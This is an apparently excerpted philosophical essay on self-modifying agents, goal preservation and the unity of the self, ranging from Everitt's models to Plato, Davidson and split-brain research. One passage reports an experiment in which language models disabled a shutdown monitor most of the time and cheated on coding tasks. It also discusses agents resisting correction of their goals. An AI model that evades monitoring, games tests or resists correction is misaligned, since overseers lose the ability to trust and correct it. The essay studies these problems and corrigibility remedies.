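If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the most the agent could achieve is 10. Its loss is at most 0.01 at the first step, but could be about 1 by step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. The loss can grow like this because the agent discounts the future. A modification that will do great harm much later looks only slightly bad today, so an agent that makes slight mistakes might choose it.

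Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is slightly wrong, again by 0.01, loses at most 0.2 at any step, because it protects its almost correct goals. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim a typical agent would do so badly. But people are surely closer to the agent that chooses imperfectly, and they also discount the future.

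Recent work has questioned whether an agent could foresee the effects of changing itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, which concerns what a computer can work out about programs, to prove that no single algorithm can tell, for every program, whether a given property of its behaviour will survive the next modification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a related impossibility result by constructing programs whose behaviour depends on their own description.

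These results rule out a test that works for every possible change, but an agent could still restrict itself to changes it can check. Everitt and colleagues mention Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. However, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness, so an agent can't fully certify a successor either. The paper suggests that agents could settle for approximate trust over a limited period, but they would need a good enough model of themselves to predict what a change would do, which Roseann also lacks when she enters the convent.

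A change can also damage the agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that use limited evidence to revise how they learn. Each revision may look like an improvement, but together they can leave the agent considering more hypotheses than it can tell apart with its data. It would then be worse at discovering its mistakes.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

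Everitt and colleagues describe how a realistic agent behaves, but they don't show that a rational agent has to be realistic. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Their argument concerns means-rationality, or taking suitable means to whatever ends one has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it when the time comes to act on it, so it never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has.

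An online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* includes the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. A critic thinks Ronya fails once, because on Monday she could foresee that she would turn down cake, but Southan thinks she doesn't fail at all, because by Tuesday eating cake is no longer her goal.

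Another critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that end.

The critic seems right about Marian, because her goal is about the wall, not her record of satisfying her goals. Gandhi likewise cares about murder itself, so knowing that he will stop minding it wouldn't comfort him. Southan's count would be correct for an agent whose only aim was never to fail at anything it currently wanted, since such an agent could abandon any goal without loss.

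One participant suggested that the argument restates the theorem about hedonistic agents. Southan replied that it doesn't, because a hedonistic agent has a positive reason to change its goals, whereas the paper says only that changing them need not be irrational. The paper therefore gives no reason to expect agents to abandon their goals. It does show that to predict that an agent will protect its goals, one needs to know how it cares about them, as well as how clever it is.

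### What has to survive the change

For an agent to change its goals deliberately, something in it must evaluate the change and last long enough to carry it out. In Everitt and colleagues' model, this takes a single step. The agent uses its current utility function to choose the next one, which takes over immediately. The model also assumes some modularity, since the agent can change its goals without changing its beliefs.

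*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent more finely, into the hypotheses it can represent, its method of learning, its memory, its source of reward and a layer that decides which changes to accept. An engineer could replace the source of reward in such an agent and leave the deciding layer intact. But if that layer judged changes only by the reward they would bring, it would have no separate standard.

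People usually change more slowly. Suppose Lena decides to care less about discipline, and the change requires taking a pill every morning for a year. By spring she might no longer be disciplined enough to keep taking them. She would need a motive that the pills didn't affect, or an arrangement made in advance, like the one Odysseus made with his crew. Jill's position is easier because she gives up cocaine out of attachment to her daughter, which doesn't fade along with the craving.

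This difference matters for Kendler and Woodward's account. Jill judges and changes one of her states on the basis of another, and the two can have separate causes. A realistic agent with only one goal can use only that goal to judge whether to keep it. If it replaced the goal because doing so would serve the goal better, it would modify itself without any independent source of change. So self-modification isn't always self-intervention, and the fact that a program rewrites its own goals doesn't show that it has independent parts of the kind Kendler and Woodward describe.

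*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, proposes something closer to Jill's arrangement. It recommends that developers be able to test a system's standards independently of the rule the system is revising, because a system that revises its skills and its evaluator together may lose its reference points.

### Could an agent that protects its goals improve them?

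An agent that judges every change by its present goals can improve a good deal by finding better means, correcting its beliefs and dropping lesser goals that conflict with more important ones, as Jill does if she gives up cocaine for her daughter's sake. But if her most basic goals were mistaken, she couldn't discover this by asking how well a replacement would serve them, because her present goals will nearly always do best on that test.

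It would help if Lena's basic goal left room for learning. Suppose she wants to spend her evenings on whatever is most worthwhile, and believes that this is the violin. If a friend persuades her that teaching children is more worthwhile, she can take it up without changing her basic goal, because only her belief about how to meet it has changed. The television pill would give her no evidence that watching television is more worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues point out that the way an agent learns its values matters, because a realistic agent that learns by replacing its utility function will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

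To call a change an improvement, we also need to know the reasons for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that it is hard to distinguish progress from arbitrary change in models built only on preferences, because they don't usually represent what would justify one change over another. In such a model, Lena's conversation with her friend and a blow to the head might produce the same new preferences.

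Someone else could also correct the agent's goals. Realistic agents normally resist this, just as Gandhi resists the pill. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows how to rebuild nearly any goal so that an agent accepts changes made through an approved channel. The agent can refuse a change without penalty, but its reward for each action is the value that action would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

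Suppose a robot would score 10 by going straight to its target and refusing any request to shut down, 9 by first taking a detour to disable such requests, and 5 by going straight there and accepting them. If a reward makes up the 5 points lost by accepting and adds a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting earns 10.1, more than any other option. The robot has no reason to tamper with its own goal, because it receives the reward when it chooses an action, before any tampering could take effect.

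Hudson tried this on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and they knew a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When their goal was simply to pass, and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the new goal, they did so 1% of the time, though they cheated about as often as before. The experiment shows that such a goal can work as an instruction, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the goal would keep it.

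An agent like this could end up with better goals than it started with, although someone else would have started the change, as a therapist does with a patient. Hudson warns that people could use the same channel to make an agent serve private interests, so who controls the channel matters as much as the agent's willingness to change.

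## What independent parts show about the unity of the self

A robot with a channel for corrections depends on other people to improve its goals. If Jill made her own craving fade, the correction came from within her, and Kendler and Woodward conclude that she has mental capacities at least partly independent of one another. René Descartes would have rejected this, because he held that minds, unlike bodies, have no parts. *On Being Someone* quotes his report of considering himself only as a thinking thing: "I cannot distinguish in myself any parts".

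But people who say the self is one don't always mean what Descartes meant. A company can have departments that change separately and still have one bank account and one board of directors. So we have to ask which kind of unity Jill's independent capacities would threaten.

### Five senses of unity

Jill could be one self in at least five senses:

1. One stream of consciousness: she experiences everything she is aware of at a given moment together, as when she tastes her coffee while hearing the radio.
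2. One deliberating point of view: she weighs all her reasons together and reaches a single verdict about what to do.
3. One ranking of motives: a single order of strength among her desires settles what she does.
4. One mechanism: the processes that produce her behaviour are so tightly connected that none of them can change separately.
5. One owner: all her mental states belong to the same person.

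Kendler and Woodward's argument bears on the unity of mechanism. If Jill intervened on her craving, her mind can't be as tightly connected as Cartwright's toaster, in which nothing can move the rack without moving the lever. She could still be one mechanism in a looser sense, as a car is even though a mechanic can replace its brakes without touching the steering.

To show that Jill has more than one stream of consciousness, we would also have to assume that capacities which work independently have separate experiences. Sight and hearing are a counterexample. People can go deaf without losing any sight, yet someone at a concert sees the violinist and hears the violin in a single experience. Jill presumably felt her craving and her shame in a single experience too.

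We could conclude that Jill has more than one deliberating point of view only if her craving also weighed reasons and reached verdicts. But a craving can push someone towards a drug without involving any judgment about whether to take it. Cravings sometimes bring arguments to mind, such as the thought that one last time can't hurt, but Jill can consider that thought alongside her reasons for quitting.

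Ordinary choices suggest that motives with independent causes can compete on a single scale, which the argument for separate rankings has to deny. A woman's hunger depends on when she last ate, and her love of music may come from her childhood, yet with one free hour she can prefer a concert to dinner. Her choices alone also wouldn't show that she has separate rankings, since models with one self and models with two can predict the same choices.

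To conclude that a person's independent parts have separate owners, we would have to assume that a state with independent causes belongs to somebody else. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, lists features that philosophers usually say distinguish a whole person from the underlying machinery, including consciousness, acting for reasons, rational coherence and responsibility. He doubts that whole persons form a separate level of reality. He points out that a person's arm has a length but no height and her body has a height but no length, yet nobody thinks this puts her body on a higher level than her arm. He also knows of no case in which cognitive scientists gave up a better model of their data for a worse one because the worse one fitted philosophers' claims about whole persons.

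If Rupert is right, we can't learn much about the self from the way people use the word "I". But even he could reject the assumption about owners, because nobody but Jill has her craving. She might say that it wasn't really her who wanted the cocaine. Similarly, McGinn notes in *Modularity and the Self* that we readily say our eyes deceive us, but not that our reason does, as if reason were closer to who we are. Such remarks show which of their states people identify with, but not that their other states belong to someone else.

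So the argument from self-intervention supports conclusions only about the unity of mechanism. To go further it would need another premise, and the available ones are all doubtful. Plato and Davidson argued for a more divided mind on other grounds.

### Plato's thirsty man

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates consider people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. His argument runs roughly as follows:

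1. The same thing can't do opposite things in the same respect, towards the same object, at the same time.
2. Wanting to drink and refusing to drink are opposites.
3. Thirsty people sometimes do both at once towards the same drink.
4. So they want the drink with one part of the soul and refuse it with another.

Socrates tests the principle on cases that seem to break it. A man can stand still while moving his hands, but then one part of him is still while another moves. A spinning top stays in one place while it turns, but its axis is at rest and its rim is moving. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it towards him with the other.

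Socrates calls the part that thirsts appetite and the part that refuses reason. He adds a third part, spirit, which includes anger and shame. His evidence is the story of Leontius, who passed some corpses lying near an executioner. Leontius wanted to look and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. In the end he ran up to the corpses and stared, cursing his eyes. If Jill wanted cocaine and was ashamed of wanting it when her daughter walked in, Plato would say that she wanted it with her appetite and was ashamed with her spirit.

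The weak point is the claim that wanting and refusing are opposites in the relevant sense. Two children can pull a sledge in opposite directions without the sledge having two parts, but a child can't both pull it and not pull it at the same time. Likewise, Jill can't both want cocaine and not want it, but she can want it and also want to stay away from it. Plato could reply that there are still two children, so a person with opposing motives must contain two sources of motivation. That is plausible, but two such sources are no more than the partly independent capacities that Kendler and Woodward already accept.

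The argument could also yield too many parts. A man with a few coins left may want both to spend them on beer and to save them for tobacco. By the same reasoning, his appetite would have a part for beer and a part for tobacco. Conflict between two motives shows that they are different, but Plato needs something more to sort them into three lasting parts.

### Davidson's flower

Davidson (1982), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, uses irrationality to argue that the mind is divided into parts. He agrees that conflict alone doesn't divide it. There is some reason against almost everything people do, and someone who judges what would be best overall must already have brought the competing considerations together.

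His main example, adapted from Freud, is a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realises that the branch may stick out of the hedge and hurt someone, so he goes back and returns it to the path. Each of these actions is reasonable. But suppose he had judged that, all things considered, the danger wasn't worth the time and trouble of going back, and had gone back anyway.

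He still has a reason to go, which is to remove the danger. He also accepts the principle that one should do what one judges best overall, but he ignores it. According to Davidson, his desire to move the branch first counts as a consideration in his judgement, where he finds it outweighed, and then causes him to ignore the principle. The desire is not a reason to ignore it, because wanting to move a branch is no argument against the principle. Similarly, a young man's wish to have shapely calves may cause him to believe that he has them, though the wish is not evidence for the belief.

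Davidson finds it puzzling that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, because we normally explain what people think and do by giving their reasons. He sees no puzzle when the cause and the effect are in different minds. Suppose you want your neighbour to come into your garden, so you grow a beautiful flower there, and she comes in to look at it. Your wish caused her visit, but it wasn't her reason for coming, and she may not have known about it. Davidson proposes that something similar happens within one person. On his view, the mind has partly independent structures, each a set of beliefs and desires that fit together better than the mind as a whole does. The boundary between two of them lies wherever one state causes another without being a reason for it.

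He adds two qualifications that his critics sometimes miss. The structures can overlap, so the same belief may belong to more than one, and none of them has to be an agent in its own right.

At the end of the essay, Davidson applies the idea to people who disapprove of one of their own desires and act to change it. The reason for the change, he writes, "comes from an independent source". Kendler and Woodward defended much the same claim almost forty years later. In Jill's case, her daughter's distress gives Jill a reason to get rid of her desire for the pleasure of cocaine, but it doesn't show that cocaine is less pleasant. If the desire then fades, Davidson would say that her concern for her daughter weakened it only as a cause. He regards this kind of self-criticism as admirable, so on his account a partition isn't always a sign that something has gone wrong.

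However, Davidson's boundaries may be so easy to find that they show little about whether a person is one self. He mentions remembering a name by humming a tune, but only to show that a mental cause that isn't a reason needn't be irrational. The tune brings back the name without being a reason for it, so by his test the two should lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

John Heil thinks we can explain weakness of will without partitioning the mind. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses Heil's example of Wayne, who insults a student against his better judgement. On Heil's account, Wayne ranks his desire to insult the student low among his reasons, but the desire is stronger than its rank suggests. Davidson would accept this explanation for someone who doesn't hold the principle of acting on his best judgement. For someone who does, he thinks we still have to explain why the principle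 had no effect. But Wayne's attachment to the principle may also have been weaker than his desire, in which case Heil's explanation covers the principle's failure too.

Heil's account is simpler and seems at least as good. It still requires that how Wayne ranks a desire can vary separately from how strong the desire is. So someone can reject Davidson's partition and still accept the kind of independence that Kendler and Woodward need.

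Davidson himself points out that we can divide a mind only so far. We work out what people believe and want by assuming that their attitudes mostly fit together. If Jill said she loved her daughter, but nothing else she said or did fitted this, we would start to doubt that she loved her, rather than conclude that her love belonged to a separate part of her mind. The more inconsistency we attribute to people, the less confident we can be that we have described their attitudes correctly.

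### Do the parts have to be agents?

Philosophers who divide the mind to explain self-deception disagree about how divided it must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), Amélie Rorty proposed relatively autonomous subagents with their own beliefs and intentions, David Pears proposed a separate centre of agency, and Davidson required only a boundary between conflicting attitudes.

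Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, attributes a stronger view to Davidson, that one part of the mind actually deceives another. His example is a woman who convinces herself that her failing business is about to recover. If part of her were deceiving the rest, that part would need the goal of deceiving, a belief that the business was failing, a way to pass on false information, and knowledge of what the rest of her already believed. Such a part would be close to a second person, and Van Leeuwen quotes Mark Johnston's complaint that Davidson makes the self-deceiver a victim of "something like multiple-personality". The complaint seems fair against Rorty and Pears, but less fair against *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, where Davidson explicitly denies that the parts must be agents.

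Johnston (1988) raises a more serious objection to Davidson in *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind*. He thinks that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, even in an unpartitioned mind. The woman's anxiety about her business may lead her to believe that it will recover, because the belief makes her less anxious. Neither she nor any part of her has to intend the deception. Johnston compares such processes to the way a plant turns towards the light. If he is right, the causes that puzzled Davidson are an ordinary feature of minds and don't require a mind to be divided. Jill's shame could have weakened her craving directly, much as bad news can take away someone's appetite.

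Treating the parts as agents may also lead to an endless regress. *Self-Deception and Confabulation* raises this objection against Pears, using the example of a doctor who refuses to believe that he has cancer. For Pears, the doctor also has a cautionary belief that this refusal is irrational, which he keeps in a subsystem that is itself an agent. We then don't know where the subagents will end. Another objection is that this describes one agent deceiving another, rather than a man deceiving himself.

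The regress is easier to see with self-control. Suppose we explain how Jill resisted her craving by saying that a manager inside her resisted it. The manager must have been able to hold out when giving in would have been easier. If that took self-control, and self-control requires an inner manager, then the manager needs its own manager, and so on without end.

The regress starts only if a part has the ability that we introduced it to explain. Ben's promise to his sister directs his attention away from the cookies, and because a promise has no desires, we don't need another part to control it. The explanation can stop as long as the parts are simpler than the person.

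Even philosophers who don't believe in inner agents can slip into talking about them. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) describes a pressure to picture people as ghosts who stand behind themselves and sometimes intervene in their own minds. The phrase "Jill intervened on her craving" can encourage this picture because it seems to treat the craving as separate from Jill. It is more accurate to say that her attachment to her daughter acted on her craving, and that both were hers.

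Even if the parts of the mind are not agents, we still need a reason to draw the boundaries between them where we do. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* quotes the philosopher Zina Ward's warning that a view that divides the mind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". A sensible way to apply her warning is to look for evidence of a partition besides the conflict it is meant to explain.

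Julia Haas's decision systems do fairly well by this standard. In The Brains Blog, she discusses Davidson's example of lying in bed and realising that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better to stay where he is and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up to brush them anyway. Haas's explanation is that his habitual system took over because brushing his teeth had so reliably been the right thing to do. Researchers can look for a habitual system without relying on cases of weak will, as in the experiments with overfed animals.

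Davidson's partition of the mind is a weaker account. It is useful for describing irrationality but explains rather little. He places a boundary wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it, so every case of wishful thinking or weakness of will automatically confirms that a boundary exists, and no experiment could show that he put it in the wrong place.

Kendler and Woodward's independent capacities could pass Ward's test because researchers can look for them in experiments, though only for one pair of states at a time.

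### One agent made out of parts

Christine Korsgaard accepts that people have parts and argues that acting unifies them. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she asks us to imagine that the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do and each sends its own orders to your limbs. Neither will get anything done unless they agree. You have only one body to act with, so you need one decision. On this view, we have to be unified because we have to act, and we don't discover this unity by looking inside ourselves.

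In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard distinguishes two models of a soul with parts, both of which she finds in Plato. On the combat model, reason and appetite fight, and the winner moves the body. She objects that the person then seems to be missing, since the action belongs to whichever part won. On the constitutional model, the soul is like a city with laws. Appetite makes a proposal and reason decides on it, and the result is the act of the whole person, just as a decision is the act of a whole city when its officials follow the constitution.

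If Korsgaard is right, Jill's independent capacities are what she had to unify when she decided, so they don't threaten her unity as an agent. But if acting requires unity, it is hard to see how taking cocaine against her better judgement could have been something Jill did. Korsgaard answers that action comes in degrees, so people can act badly by unifying themselves badly. That is reasonable, though it means someone could be an agent without being very unified.

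Her argument from having one body is less convincing. Two people in a rowing boat also have to agree on a direction to get anywhere, and they are still two people. Sharing a body explains why a person's parts must coordinate, but parts can coordinate without being one agent.

Carol Rovane argues in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) that an agent's unity depends on a commitment to work out what would be best in light of everything in some set of beliefs and aims. An agent exists wherever there is such a commitment, so it doesn't have to be a single human being. Several scientists who pursue a project together and try to reach one view on every question that bears on it could form one agent. A human being with unrelated projects could contain several.

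Such unity takes effort, and people can keep up the commitment or drop it. Suppose Jill had kept her drug use and her life as a mother completely separate, with different friends and aims, and had never asked how the two fitted together. On Rovane's view, we could say that two agents had been living one human life. When her daughter walked in, Jill could no longer avoid the question. If she then tried to decide what to do by considering everything she cared about, quitting made her more unified. Her craving and her attachment to her child could still have separate causes, since the commitment is to consider them together, not to make them depend on each other.

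This seems right about unity of deliberation, because it explains why people can lose that unity and regain it while their brains stay much the same. It is less plausible as an account of who owns Jill's states, because if she had died of an overdose during those years, one person would have died.

### Agents in segments

Millgram doubts that agents need to be unified. He focuses on Michael Bratman's theory because he considers it the best version of the mainstream view. According to Bratman, long-lasting policies about what to count as a reason unify a person. A hiring committee might decide in advance to give a candidate's research area great weight and ignore seniority, and individuals can adopt similar policies for their own decisions. Since these policies help to make someone the same person over time, Bratman thinks that a desire is really yours when you endorse it through one of them.

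Millgram denies that whatever holds a thing together speaks for it. The police may hold a state together, but the state's views aren't whatever the police say they are. He also doubts that many people have consistent policies. Children pick up policies from parents, television and other children, and there is no reason to expect these to agree.

His main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to base no important decision on outlandish rumours, and to keep politics out of his career. These policies have worked well for him. Now he has lost his post, the rumours are terrible, and his supervisor tells him that things will get better. Following his policies would mean staying, and they give him no reason to drop them. If he drops them and leaves the country, he is surely thinking for himself, but Bratman's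 theory can't explain how the decision was fully his own.

According to Millgram, human beings survive by specialising in one way of life and moving on to another when they have to. Each way of life has its own standards, but people usually can't use those standards to decide when to give them up or what to adopt next. So a normal life is divided into segments that may each be well organised, but no policy connects them. Millgram thinks this is healthy, because people whose policies covered everything could never admit that they had been completely wrong.

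Millgram may exaggerate how little survives from one segment to the next. The professor presumably wanted to stay alive both before and after he changed his mind, and that wish gave him a reason to leave. Millgram could reply that wanting to live didn't help the professor decide whether to believe the rumours. Even so, a motive that lasts through the change gives the professor more continuity than a division into separate segments implies.

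The disunity Millgram describes is spread over time. A professor whose policies change completely in 1935 may have been perfectly unified in 1934 and in 1936. Kendler and Woodward's partly independent capacities, by contrast, can exist in one person at the same time. So neither kind of disunity implies the other. Of the four cases, Roseann's is the clearest example of a segmented life. If her old standards gave her no reason to enter a convent, and the convent then taught her new standards, her life may have had two segments even if no part of her ever acted on another.

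### Two hemispheres, one patient

Neurosurgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested patients who had had this operation. A patient looked at the middle of a screen while words appeared briefly on either side. Each hemisphere receives information from the opposite side of the screen, and the left hemisphere controls speech in most people. If "key" appeared on the left and "ring" on the right, the patient would say the word was "ring". But the patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, would pick out a key by touch from a group of hidden objects.

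Many researchers concluded that these patients have two streams of consciousness, one with "key" in it and one with "ring". Outside the laboratory, though, the patients generally hold conversations, make plans and carry them out using both hands, like anybody else. If these researchers are right, the patients have two streams of consciousness but are, for most purposes, one agent.

Agency can also break down without showing how many streams of consciousness a patient has. In the weeks after the operation, some patients' hands have worked against each other. One hand might button a shirt while the other undid it. A patient may watch both hands and be annoyed with one of them, as we would expect if she had one stream of consciousness and poor control of a hand.

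In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned the claim about two streams. They tested two patients who could report that something had appeared, and roughly where, anywhere in their field of vision, equally well by speaking or by using either hand. But the patients couldn't say whether two things on opposite sides were the same. The researchers concluded that perception had split but consciousness hadn't. Critics reply that one hemisphere may have picked up cues from what the other made the body do. The question remains open because there are so few patients and some pathways between their hemispheres are still intact.

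We can judge whether these patients are unified as agents without answering that question. Researchers study consciousness by asking what a patient can experience or compare together, and agency by asking whether she can form one plan and carry it out. The answers can differ, so evidence that Jill has partly independent capacities can't settle both questions at once. And if people can remain one agent for most purposes after losing the main connection between the halves of their brain, having a craving and an attachment with different causes is unlikely to make anyone two agents.

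### What acted on what when Jill stopped

Of these philosophers, only Kendler and Woodward wrote about Jill, so the other rows of the table apply views developed for other cases.

| View | What acted on what | What happens to her unity |
|---|---|---|
| Kendler and Woodward | Her attachment to her daughter weakened her craving from outside the craving's usual causes | She has separable capacities but may be one in every other sense |
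| Plato | Reason, with shame on its side, held appetite back | Her soul has three parts, which are in order when reason rules |
| Davidson | Her concern for her daughter changed her desire for cocaine as a cause, without being a reason within that desire's own set of attitudes | Her mind has a boundary in it, but she is one person |
| Johnston | Shame or anxiety weakened her craving directly | Her mind is one, with no inner agents |
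| Korsgaard | Jill as a whole turned down what her craving proposed | She makes herself one agent by deciding |
| Rovane | Jill considered her drug use and her life as a mother together, and gave up what didn't fit | She is one agent as long as she keeps up the commitment |
| Millgram | Jill abandoned her old way of deciding, though no policy of hers told her to | One segment of her life may have ended and another begun |

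Some of these descriptions can be true together. Jill's attachment could have weakened her craving while she, as a whole, decided to quit. But the descriptions differ on whether her craving has to change. On Plato's and Korsgaard's accounts, it could have stayed as strong as ever, and a record of its strength might show whether it did. Such a record wouldn't help us choose between Davidson and Johnston, because they can agree that her concern for her daughter weakened her craving and still disagree about whether that requires a divided mind.
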